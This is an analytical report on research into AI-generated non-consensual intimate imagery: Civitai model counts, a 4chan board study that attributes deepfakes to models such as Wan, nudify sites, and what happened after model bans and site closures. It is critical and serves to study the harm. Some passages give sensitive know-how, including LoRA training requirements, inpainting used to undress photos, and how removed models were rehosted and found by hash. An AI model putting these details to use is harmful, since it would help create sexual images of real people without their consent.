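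Counts of files that depict real people leave out general-purpose add-ons. One of these, "Nudify XL: Better Bodies", had 363,060 downloads in January 2025, a quarter as many as the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" files combined. It isn't counted because it depicts no one in particular, but it may be more useful for making fake nudes than most of the files that are counted.

People also have many harmless reasons to want a face file. A fan might put a favourite singer in a fantasy landscape, a satirist might draw a minister as a Roman emperor, and some people train files on themselves. Outsiders can't easily check such explanations. Ghosh and colleagues found three paid requests on Civitai in which the requesters said they were the person to be depicted. After other users questioned the ethics of a fourth request, the requester said the pictures showed his wife.

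### What posted images add

Civitai itself has some evidence of what people do with these files, because users post the images they make. Wagner and Cetinic collected the records of 40,630,560 images posted between November 2022 and December 2024. Many of the records list the prompt, base model and add-ons used. One sample record is for an image of a polka-dotted squirrel made with a Flux model and a LoRA. A researcher can use such records to establish that someone used a file, and roughly when and for what, which can't be learned from a download count.

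The posted images made with each of the 33,804 real-person add-ons could be counted, but neither team reports such a count. It would give a minimum for general use but show very little about NCII. The site forbade explicit images of real people, so people who make them have good reason not to post them under the add-on they used.

Civitai rates images on five levels, from PG to XXX, using Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and human reviewers. Wagner and Cetinic counted images above the lowest level as not safe for work, and found that their share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The share of pornographic images could be lower, because the second level covers revealing clothes and violence. Such classifiers also tend to rate pictures of women as explicit more readily than pictures of men.

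The monthly figures in the first version of Wagner and Cetinic's paper show a less steady rise. The share was already 51% in February 2023 and stayed near half until September. It then climbed to about 80% by June 2024 and levelled off. Meanwhile, the number of new images per month grew from 27,000 in January 2023 to 5.5 million in December 2024. With the share also rising, the monthly number of images above the lowest level grew about 400-fold.

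The researchers ran software that estimates age and gender on a sample of about 40,000 images and found roughly six women for every man, with an average apparent age of 24 for the women and 31 for the men. These figures do not show a trend in images of real people, because the software cannot distinguish real people from invented ones and much of Civitai is devoted to anime characters.

### Do the counts measure demand?

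The 34,439 files had 15 million downloads. The number of files is a poor measure of how much people want fake pictures of others, because a small group of people supplies most of them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" files. One account uploaded 975, and 1,397 accounts uploaded one each. The other half of the accounts uploaded 96% of the files. Tips on the site can't have been much of an incentive, since the files had earned about $1,500 in total, or four cents each.

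New base models also increase the number of files. After Flux was released, anyone who wanted to generate a familiar face with it needed a new add-on. Uploads of "Celebrity" files jumped that month. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux made deepfakes easier to produce, and they may well be right, but some of the jump could be uploaders remaking add-ons they had already made for Stable Diffusion.

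Downloads are a closer measure of demand. The average "Celebrity" file had about 430, and the top 100 files accounted for only a tenth of the total, so people were interested in thousands of different faces. As on Hugging Face, though, the total doesn't show how many people downloaded the files or how many pictures they made. Someone who used a file in an online generator may not have downloaded it.

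Comparisons between targets are more reliable than totals. In the hand-labelled sample, women accounted for 96% of the files and over 98% of Civitai downloads, which suggests downloaders favoured women even more than uploaders did. Of the 100 most popular "Celebrity" files, 46 depicted film and television actors, 25 musicians, 14 pornographic performers and 13 internet personalities.

Paid requests are the most direct evidence of demand. Civitai let users post "bounties", offers of the site's virtual currency for something they wanted made. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They used GPT-4.1 to find the ones that asked for depictions of a real person, and one of them checked each result by hand. This left 323 requests, or 6.7%, of which 289 were for depictions of women. Across all bounties, LoRAs were the most common request, and the average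 payment was five or six dollars.

The share of bounties that request real people is less than half the share of add-ons that depict them. Bounties measure unmet demand, since people pay for what they can't find for free, and the most famous actresses already had several files each. I therefore doubt that the gap shows uploaders were overestimating the demand for celebrities. Civitai had also banned requests for real people in August 2024, partway through the period.

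Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit, but this is almost certainly an undercount. GPT-4.1 would not process the most explicit pictures, so the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of bounties that Civitai had rated as explicit. The search would therefore have missed any woman identified only by an attached photograph. Someone who wanted fake nudes could also request a non-explicit add-on of a person's face and then use it to generate the nudes themselves.

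### Targets that a public hub will miss

Early misuse of Stable Diffusion concentrated on celebrities. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this changed after September 2022, when a technique called DreamBooth let users teach a model a new face from three to five photographs, which could come from social media or a school yearbook.

Add-ons need somewhat more material. Hawkins and colleagues report that training a Flux LoRA takes as little as 20 images, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They gathered these figures from file descriptions, a guide on Civitai and online tutorials, without training a LoRA themselves. The 15-minute figure comes from a claim in one YouTube video, and some of the most popular files used about 200 images. They also say a consumer laptop would be enough, which seems optimistic because few laptops had that much graphics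 memory at the time. Still, anyone with an expensive gaming computer could train such a file in an evening, and most people have 20 pictures of themselves online.

Neither study found many ordinary people. Hawkins and colleagues give one example of a target with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. More than a thousand "Celebrity" files had an Instagram tag, but files depicting major stars could have that tag too. Wang and colleagues found uploaders who had taken training pictures directly from the social media accounts of identifiable people, a likely source for files depicting private people.

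The methods used to identify the people depicted work better for famous people. Someone checking names on Google will recognise an actress more easily than a nurse. The same problem affects counts of how many different people the files depict. In the first version of their paper, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file titles, used one language model to identify the people, and counted 16,078 individuals. In the revised version, they used three models and kept a person only if at least two gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender, which left 8,243. The stricter rule must have removed some people whom the first model had misidentified or invented. It would also have removed real people too obscure for the models to identify, and the totals don't show how many there were of each.

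A more basic reason is that people upload files for an audience. Strangers want an actress's face, but hardly any want the face of a particular classmate, colleague or former girlfriend. Publishing such a file would also create evidence against the uploader. Yet private individuals are common targets. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. A search for "Celebrity" would not find these targets, and a file shared only among a few students would not reach 250 downloads.

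Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRAs through its site in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. In January 2025 the site had only about 221,000 public add-ons from its entire history, including those trained elsewhere. Some of the unpublished files must be failed attempts or successive versions of a published one, but people still seem to have kept a large share of what they trained private. Civitai's figure also excludes anything they trained on their own computers.

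Some abuse involves no add-on. With inpainting, a generator redraws part of an existing photograph, so a boy can select a classmate's clothes in a holiday picture and have the software replace them. This requires only one photograph and a general model, so there is no add-on named after her that anyone could count.

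## Tracing images and videos on a 4chan board back to open models

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied explicit pictures and videos that people had already posted, rather than what somebody could make with a LoRA of an actress from a public hub. They tried to establish which models had generated the files and whether the people in them were famous. All the files came from the Adult Requests board of 4chan, a forum where most people post without a name. A user there typically uploads an ordinary photograph of someone and asks for a sexual version, and another user may post one. The board sets no explicit limits on who can be a target.

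The study therefore offers a rare chance to check what the hubs seemed to show against realized misuse.

### From 49,874 files to 24,105

Cui and colleagues collected the board's archived threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. In those 41 days, users started 3,661 threads, wrote 80,366 posts and attached 49,874 media files. Many of the files were memes, real pornography or ordinary photographs attached to requests, so the team filtered the images in several stages.

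The researchers first removed images that weren't sexual, using Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, the same small model that topped the download list in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot of Hugging Face. They then sent the remaining images to Hive, a commercial detector that scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated, and kept the 13,539 that scored above 0.5.

Hive tends to classify a photograph as real when AI has replaced only the clothes, so the team trained its own detector for these undressed photographs and found another 2,363. The detector made no mistakes on a validation set of only 42 images, so its true error rate could easily be several percent.

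The team watched 200 of the 8,203 videos, judged more than 98% of that sample to be AI-generated sexual content, and counted all 8,203 without filtering. With the 15,902 images, that makes 24,105 items, or nearly 600 a day.

None of these steps checks that the person in a picture exists. A sexual image of an invented woman would pass every filter and count as NCII, and she would count as a non-celebrity because nobody could recognise her. Because the board is devoted to requests, most of the pictures surely show real people, but the total probably includes some that don't.

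### Naming the generator

Hive also returns a ranked list of the generators most likely to have produced an image. Cui and colleagues assigned each image to the top-ranked generator. For a video, they ran the detector on five random frames and took a majority vote. They left out photographs edited to undress people, because most of each photograph is genuine and the detector has little generated content to analyze.

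Wan, a family of video generators from Alibaba, ranked first for 66.5% of the videos, followed by Tencent's HunyuanVideo with 7.3%. Among the fully generated images, the Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% and Flux for 15.3%. The paper's abstract gives 42.7% for Stable Diffusion, but the main text consistently gives 42.4%, a difference of only about 40 images. More importantly, these Stable Diffusion images make up only 36% of all the images the team found.

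The team chose Hive because earlier research had found it the best automated tool for telling AI images from real ones. Identifying which model generated an image is a different and harder task, and the paper doesn't report how accurately Hive does it. Hive can presumably name only generators it has learned to recognise, so it may label a new model's output as the work of an older, related model.

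Wan could still lead even if the detector made many errors. Even if the detector recognised every Wan video, it would have to mislabel a third of the other videos as Wan for Wan's true share to fall to half. The image figures are more sensitive to error. If the detector recognised 80% of Stable Diffusion images and mislabelled 20% of the rest as Stable Diffusion, the true share would be 37%. With rates of 70% and 10%, it would be 54%. Stable Diffusion probably did produce more of the images than Flux, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

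The length of the clips is weak supporting evidence for Wan. The developer's example settings produce clips of 5.06 seconds, and three-quarters of the videos on the board lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds. But short clips take less compute to make with any model.

Even a correct label doesn't show who ran the model. Alibaba sells hosted access to some versions of Wan, and other companies' websites can run open models for their customers. If someone bought a clip from such a website and posted it on 4chan, it would look the same in these data as a clip made on someone's own computer. The label also identifies only the model family, not the particular derivative, so an investigator can't use it to find the account that uploaded the derivative.

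### What users passed around

The threads also linked to 4,216 models that were still available. SDXL, a later member of the Stable Diffusion family, was the base model for 35.9% of them, and Flux for 29.5%. Publishers had explicitly described 1,451 of the models as for sexual content. Of these, 864 were LoRAs of specific people, and 98.6% of those LoRAs depicted women.

Cui and colleagues overstate their evidence when they take the similarity between the links and the detector's labels as confirmation that people used these files to make the posted pictures. The same two families lead both lists, but Flux's share of the links is almost twice its share of the images. The sexual LoRAs also cover only 492 people, whereas the team identified 2,700 celebrities in the pictures and videos. At least 2,200 of those celebrities had no such LoRA among the links, so people must have found one elsewhere,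 used a LoRA with an innocent description, or made the images and videos without one.

Almost all the sexual models reached the board through a single archive site. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted nearly all of them, and 63% had disappeared from those hubs at least once. A researcher who counted only the files on the two hubs in early 2026 would have missed many that were still circulating.

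### Famous or not

The study's best-known result is that 55.8% of the items depict people who aren't celebrities (60.3% of videos and 53.5% of images). Non-celebrities probably make up a larger share of the individuals depicted than of the items, because a few celebrities appear repeatedly (the top 50 account for 38% of the celebrity items).

The team used Google's Gemini model to sort 24,105 items. Gemini first tried to identify the person from the face alone, then checked its answer against the whole image. With only a single pass, it had too often mistaken ordinary people for celebrities. The two-pass version was right on 88% of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand.

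A known error rate makes it possible to correct the result. Call the true share of non-celebrity items p. Suppose that the classifier labels a fraction a of these items correctly, and a fraction b of the celebrity items. The share that it reports as non-celebrity is then

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

because some of the reported items are celebrities whom it failed to recognise. Setting this equal to 0.558 and solving for p gives

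p = (0.558 + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

If the classifier is right 88% of the time for both groups, p is 0.438 / 0.76, or about 58%, slightly higher than the uncorrected figure. However, the paper gives only the overall accuracy, and the error rates for the two groups could be quite different. The second and third rows below also average 88% if half of the test images showed celebrities.

| Celebrity items labelled correctly | Non-celebrity items labelled correctly | Implied non-celebrity share |
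|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | 58% |
| 80% | 96% | 47% |
| 96% | 80% | 68% |

The second row may be the most realistic. The team told Gemini to name a celebrity only when very confident, so it is more likely to miss one than to name one wrongly. The team also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a platform such as Instagram as a celebrity, and Gemini can't tell from a face how many followers someone has. Pictures of people who don't exist would also inflate the reported share of non-celebrities. The safest conclusion is that about half of the items depict non-celebrities.

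The choice of these six weeks may also have increased the number of celebrities found. The Winter Olympics took place in February 2026, and Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* describes fake sexual images of female Olympic athletes on 4chan.

The requests are firmer evidence. Cui and colleagues used a language model to find 16,876 posts requesting NCII, and it was correct on 95% of a sample of 200 posts. About 75% of the requests were for non-celebrities. If the celebrity classifier made the same errors here as in the table's second row, the true share would still be 72%. Requests are also less likely to involve invented people, since a requester usually supplies a photograph or a name.

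Cui and colleagues also say that users mostly target people in their own social circles. Some requests clearly fit this description, but a non-celebrity can also be a stranger whose photographs the requester found online. Like the bounties on Civitai, requests measure only unmet demand, so they overstate the non-celebrity share of what people want to see.

### The 4.7% baseline

According to the paper's abstract, non-celebrities make up 55.8% of targets, "compared to only 4.7% in prior studies". That would be a very large change in a few years, but the abstract gives no source for the 4.7%, and the figure doesn't appear anywhere else in the paper.

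The 4.7% figure may come from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of the largest public site for sexual deepfake videos until it closed in May 2025. Han and colleagues found that 95.3% of the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the site's videos were women. Someone may have mistaken the remaining 4.7%, the share of targets who weren't women, for the share who weren't celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues also report a 4.7%, but it is the share of Flux derivatives with sexual titles.

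Han and colleagues did count non-celebrities, and they found three times as many. Of the 1,942 people, 271 (14%) fell far below the site's standard for a celebrity, which required, for example, 100,000 followers on Instagram. The team found no online presence for 29 of them. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom few people outside the country would know. The team thinks 14% is probably too low because they didn't check the less frequent targets, though some people may have deleted their accounts after becoming targets.

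Even 14% is a poor baseline, because MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities. Its moderators enforced this loosely, but the rule must have put many people off. Han and colleagues read 263 of the site's paid requests and found eight (3%) that openly asked for someone who wasn't a celebrity. On the 4chan board, which had no such rule, the figure was about 75%. This difference is mostly evidence of how the sites' rules differed, and only weak evidence of change over time.

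Targets may still have shifted from celebrities toward private individuals. The videos on MrDeepFakes mostly came from face-swapping software that needed thousands of images of the target, which are much easier to find for an actress than for a colleague. Newer tools can work from one photograph. A MrDeepFakes member also said that people selling fakes no longer limited themselves to celebrity targets. But to measure any shift, we would need a count from the same 4chan board a few years earlier, using the same definition of a celebrity.

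### The people who answer requests

Cui and colleagues matched 22.6% of the requests to a response by looking for the same face among the generated items in the thread. They say the true rate is probably higher because the software misses small or unclear faces. The match rate was only slightly higher for celebrities (25%) than for other people (22%).

About 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, but some of the people who make the pictures use a consistent name. The team found 61 who had each posted at least five items. Together they posted 4,981 items, a fifth of the total, and the most prolific posted 780. Some left contact details for private commissions, apparently using their free work to attract paying customers. Seventeen gave other users technical advice.

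This group may be a small core that keeps the whole community going, as the paper describes it, but the data can't show that because nearly four-fifths of the items aren't attributed to the group. Those items could have come from thousands of occasional users, or from the same 61 people posting without their names. On MrDeepFakes, where uploaders had accounts, about a third of them supplied 95% of the videos.

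The team's evidence that these providers also create demand is mixed. Five of the 61 providers' threads drew more requests than any others on the board, and requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened a new thread. But some of those requesters might otherwise have posted in another thread.

It is clearer that the providers influence who becomes a target. Six of the top ten had opened threads with rules about what they would accept. One refused celebrities. Others preferred requesters who gave the woman's name and explained how they knew her, which attaches her identity to the picture and makes it easier for others to harass her. Some of the 75% therefore reflects what providers were willing to make.

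### What the hubs had shown

Hawkins and colleagues had concluded from the hubs that people were adapting Stable Diffusion and Flux to depict real people, and those two families were also the most common among the images on 4chan. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their detailed sample included only those two families.

Flux's share also differed between the models and the images. It was the base for 61% of the hand-labelled person-specific models, but for only 27% of the 4chan images that Hive assigned to either family. Its share of downloads on Civitai was closer to the image figure, at 49%. The two sets of data are more than a year apart, but the pattern would make sense if uploaders were remaking their LoRAs for Flux while many users stayed with the older model.

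The hub counts were a worse guide to who the victims were, because they covered almost entirely famous people. On 4chan, SDXL accounted for 36.4% of celebrity images but 18.2% of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the many celebrity LoRAs that work with SDXL. If they are right, the hubs give a reasonable picture of how people make fake images of celebrities but a poor picture of everything else.

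### Did anyone see Wan coming?

The hub counts by Hawkins and colleagues covered only images. Kamachee and colleagues looked at video in the autumn of 2025, a few months before the 4chan data begin. They argue that the amount of this abuse depends largely on a handful of companies, which decide what to train on, which safeguards to build in and whether to release the weights.

Kamachee and colleagues draw their main evidence from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on web data that included pornography. It filtered out adult content for the second, released in November 2022, and seems to have included it again for SDXL in 2023. The researchers counted the derivatives on Civitai tagged for sexual content and found 37,075 of the first generation, 186 of the second and 19,015 of SDXL.

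Those counts overstate how well filtering worked, because people made few derivatives of any kind from the second generation. The ratio of sexual to harmless derivatives was 0.49 for the first generation and 0.20 for the second, which implies roughly 76,000 harmless derivatives of the first and only 930 of the second. Sexual derivatives fell about 200-fold and harmless ones about 80-fold, so most of the drop came from people avoiding the second generation altogether.

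Filtering was probably one reason they avoided it. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who said people had abandoned the model because it couldn't produce sexual images, though one also complained about how it drew celebrities and imitated artists. The episode is good evidence that a developer can make its own model unattractive for this purpose, but much weaker evidence that doing so reduces the number of victims, because these users could keep the older version and later move to SDXL.

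Kamachee and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that small obstacles deter casual users, who matter here because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this to piracy, where removing links to illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison works well for hubs and search engines, which can make harmful models harder to find, but less well for a developer that filters its training data while an unfiltered rival is just as easy to download.

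For video, the team picked ten popular families of open-weight models and searched for each one on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. They assumed that people use the same models for NCII as for sexual videos in general. The table shows some of their results beside the 4chan figures.

| Model family | Sexual search hits, Reddit | Sexual models, Civitai and archive | Sexual videos, Civitai | Videos on 4chan board |
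|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40% | 62% | 94% | 66.5% |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% | 16% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% | 8% | no figure | under 7.3% |

Wan ranked first and HunyuanVideo second in the Civitai searches, as in the 4chan data, so a public signal did identify the top model on 4chan months ahead. Stable Video Diffusion ranked first on Reddit, perhaps because a search for its name also finds posts about Stable Diffusion. Predicting Wan was not very difficult, because it was the model most people on Civitai were using and also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos in the search there. The links on the 4chan board also show that its community overlaps with Civitai's.

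A forecaster who relied on what developers had published about safeguards would have expected Wan to be among the safer models. Kamachee and colleagues read these documents for ten developers, and only Alibaba, which developed Wan, mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data in its technical report, in a single sentence. The developers of Mochi 1 reported no precautions, yet Mochi 1 accounted for less than 1% of the sexual models on Civitai.

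Kamachee and colleagues infer from Wan's popularity for sexual content that Alibaba's filter was weak. This is plausible, but the filter's strength was supposed to predict misuse, so inferring it from misuse is circular. Developers' choices may well matter a great deal, but so little has been published about them that a model's quality and popularity turned out to be a better guide to its misuse.

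A test before release might have done better, but there was none to compare with the outcome. Only two of the ten developers said they had tested for sexual content, one of them in an email to the researchers, and none reported testing what its model could do after someone had fine-tuned it.

### Beyond the board

Most people who want a fake nude can get one without asking a stranger on 4chan, by uploading a photograph to a "nudify" website that removes the clothes for a small fee. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 popular sites and found that most were explicitly aimed at pictures of women. Some also place the person in sexual positions. In an article for USENIX, the same team reported that most of the sites pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in customers. Some let other businesses use their software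 to run their own nudify sites, so the 20 sites may rely on fewer than 20 models.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online harms, counted far more in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which covers 181 websites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them to the largest site. ISD did its research between December 2025 and March 2026, overlapping with the 4chan study. Prices started at about a dollar per image, and most sites offered a few free images. By comparison, sellers on MrDeepFakes asked an average of $87.50 for a custom video in 2023.

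The forty million figure counts visitors, not users or victims. Someone who tries three sites may count three times, many visitors probably leave without uploading anything, and some of the sites are general image editors with harmless uses too. But even if only one visitor in a hundred made one fake nude, that would be 400,000 a month, more than twenty times the board's output. ISD also found only sites that turn up in ordinary search engines, and many people use bots on the messaging service Telegram instead.

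Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people used Grok, xAI's hosted system, to generate about three million sexualised images in 11 days. That is more than 400 times the board's daily rate, although many would not have been explicit enough for Cui and colleagues to count. Grok is not an open-weight model, so open models' large share of the images on this board doesn't mean they account for the same share of abuse overall.

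Visitor numbers don't show which models the nudify sites run. Kamachee and colleagues say the sites usually run derivatives of open models, which is likely, since a large AI company would have good reason to cut off such a customer. In principle, a researcher could check by running a detector on the sites' output, but their basic product is a photo edited to undress the person in it, and Cui and colleagues had to leave such photos out when they identified which generators were used.

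## What happened when hosts removed models or closed

In May 2025 Civitai banned models and images of real people, including the roughly 34,000 files that Hawkins and colleagues had counted there. The ban is a rough test of whether the number of files on a hub tracks how many fake nudes people make. If so, the abuse should have fallen once the files were gone. But if the count mainly reflects what people are willing to show on one website, it could drop to zero while the abuse continued elsewhere.

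### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai depends on card payment processors because it sells memberships and Buzz, a virtual currency that users spend on generating images. In October 2025, Civitai (2025) told its users that payment processors had demanded in January that it remove all sexual content or lose their services.

Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment processors with partial restrictions. In late April it banned depictions of incest and several fetishes, stopped users from earning money on likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, according to *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media. The card processor decided to leave anyway. Civitai said in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the April changes had been necessary just to start talks with possible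 replacements.

The full ban followed on 22 May, the day the processor pulled out. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied it to any depiction of a real person, however innocent, and to film characters with an actor's face, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. The company cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but it also said it had to finish the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment firms. It kept its pornography of invented people, which the processors had also wanted it to remove.

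The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some buyers may have left because of the ban on celebrity files, but Civitai lost card payments the same week and attributes the drop to that. The drop is therefore weak evidence about demand for fake nudes.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which relied on data from Wagner and Cetinic. That is about 16,000 more than either team had counted at the start of the year. Uploads continued for four months after those counts, and the new rule also covered film characters that uploaders may not have labelled as celebrities.

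### Where the files went

By the end of 2024, people had downloaded the "Celebrity" files about 15 million times, and Civitai could not delete those copies. Users also had some warning. They began organising an archive on Discord in early May, and when Civitai announced the ban, it gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files.

By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Their pages had names such as "LORA" or "Test model" and didn't mention the person depicted. Users could find a model of a particular actress by entering its old name, old Civitai link or hash on a separate website. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. The website then showed sample pictures and a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

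The reporter found the copies by searching for details of the deleted models from a spreadsheet that Wagner and Cetinic supplied. Without a record from before the ban, he would have had little to search for. The 5,000 files are about a tenth of those deleted. This is a minimum because he could find only copies listed in one archive.

The generic names also help explain why Wang and colleagues' keyword search found so few files of real people. Some of the apparent fall since 2024 must therefore come from less labelling.

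A few accounts had uploaded most of the copies, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models and left the accounts open. One model for making sexual images of an actress had been on Hugging Face for almost five months by then. It was uploaded well before Civitai's ban, so not all of this material had moved there because of the ban.

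404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, another hub to which Civitai users had moved, restricted celebrity and pornographic models in July under similar pressure from payment processors. Such pressure can evidently still affect files after they move to another commercial hub, but it has much less effect on a volunteer archive that charges nothing.

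### A law, a closure and three other sites

None of this shows whether people made fewer fake nudes. The best evidence on that comes from a different removal in the same month.

The deepfake porn site MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes a homepage notice saying that a critical service provider had cut the site off permanently, that data had been lost and that the site would not return. A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had already said he would sign it, and did so on 19 May. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the law.

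Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other websites, using 48 weeks of posts from November 2024 to September 2025. On 4chan, they followed the Adult Requests board that Cui and colleagues later studied. They call the other two sites Website A and Website B, to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum for sexual material with a subforum for fakes and deepfakes, which allows posts only of adults it considers well known. Website B is an imageboard where users sort their own posts into categories, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

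The researchers used synthetic control to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the event. Just comparing the weeks before and after would be misleading, because a whole site can grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. Synthetic control uses other sections of the same site that the event shouldn't affect, in this case other kinds of pornography. It assigns them weights that add up to one, chosen so that their weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. The average after the event, using the same weights, is the estimate of how many posts there would have been without it.

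Here is an invented example with two comparison sections:

| Weekly posts | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section X | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Section Y | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Half of X plus half of Y | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Deepfake section | 100 | 110 | 120 | 170 |

With equal weights, the predicted number of posts matches the actual number in the deepfake section exactly for three weeks. After that, the prediction is 130 posts a week, but users wrote 170, so the estimated effect is 40 extra posts a week.

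Real data never fit this well, and a gap can open by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had targeted it. They divided each section's average squared gap after the event by its average squared gap before, then ranked the sections by this ratio. If a typical gap grew from 10 posts to 40, the ratio would be 16. If the deepfake section has the highest of the 27 ratios, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 27, or 3.7%.

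| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
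| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months. 4chan's users are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't count contributors there.

The gap equals about half the average number of weekly posts over the whole period in Website A's deepfake section, about a third on the 4chan board, and a little over a tenth for AI-generated posts on Website B.

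The 4chan figure counts all posts, including replies, not just requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro labelled 1,000 opening posts by hand and found that 86.1% requested AI-made NCII, mostly of private individuals, but replies far outnumber opening posts. In Cui and colleagues' data from early 2026, about 21% of all posts on the board were requests. If the same share held in 2025, the 3,294 extra posts would include roughly 700 extra requests a week.

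Those later data also suggest that the rise lasted. The board had about 13,700 posts a week in early 2026, compared with an average of about 10,000 in the earlier study.

### Did people move?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity to other sites. The evidence that NCII did not decline on these three sites is fairly strong, but the evidence that people moved there from MrDeepFakes is much weaker because nobody tracked individual users between sites.

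The closure of MrDeepFakes probably doesn't explain all of the growth elsewhere. In the data that Han and colleagues collected, only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes, and the site had 48,734 posts, or fewer than 200 a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, and about 2,550 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks after the House vote. That count can include the same person twice if they return after a long absence, and some of the new contributors may have only watched videos on MrDeepFakes before they started posting.

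The timing on Website A supports this. Posts in its deepfake section began to rise above the comparison in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote, so a closure in May can't explain the rise. The researchers reran the analysis with a starting date of 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The gap in posts was slightly larger, at 763 a week, and the ratio of squared gaps rose from 79 to 635, so March fits the break better than April. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the new laws.

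Better software is another possible explanation. Alibaba released the weights of its video generator Wan in February 2025, and Wan was later the most common label for videos on the 4chan board. A new generator would increase posts about deepfakes without affecting other kinds of pornography, so synthetic control would attribute the increase to the event. Civitai's ban also came in the weeks after the vote. The study calls the law and the closure a compound intervention because it can't separate their effects, but at least four things changed within about three months, counting Wan's release and Civitai's ban.

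An incident took all of 4chan down on 14 April, and the site returned on 25 April, three days before the vote. The comparison boards went down too, so the method partly allows for this, but regular users of different boards may have returned at different speeds. The statistical evidence is also weakest for 4chan. With only ten boards to rank, a board has a one-in-ten chance of coming first by luck. The researchers mark this result as significant because one in ten is the lowest probability the test could have produced, which is a generous standard.

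Website B offers little evidence about real victims. Its "AI-generated" category was new and can include pictures of women who don't exist. The two categories more closely tied to identifiable people showed no significant change, and posts in "Celebrities" fell relative to the comparison. The decline in "Celebrities" could be real, or users may have stopped choosing a label that had become risky.

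The comparison sections may have been affected too. The Act also covers real intimate images shared without consent, and some of the sections on Website A collect material from paid accounts and social media. If the law made people more cautious there, the comparison figures would fall, and the deepfake section would seem to rise even if it had not changed. Former MrDeepFakes users who also posted ordinary celebrity pictures would have the opposite effect, raising the comparison figures and hiding part of the increase in the deepfake section.

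Finally, the number of posts is a poor measure of harm. On Website B, one post can contain a few images or thousands. After a large site closes, its users have reason to repost their collections, which produces many new posts but no new images. Reposting a woman's old video on another forum harms her again but doesn't increase the number of victims.

The study is a better test of the effect of the law's announcement than of the law itself. The Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up removal procedures, eight months after the study's data ends, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that any of the three sites was taking material down.

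### Bans that reduced activity

Other bans have had more effect. Reddit closed several abusive forums in 2015. A study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that many of the forums' members left Reddit and that those who stayed used much less hate speech in its other forums. That result covers only Reddit itself. A later study by Horta Ribeiro and other colleagues followed two banned Reddit communities to the websites they set up and found fewer posts and fewer active users there, although one of the groups became more toxic.

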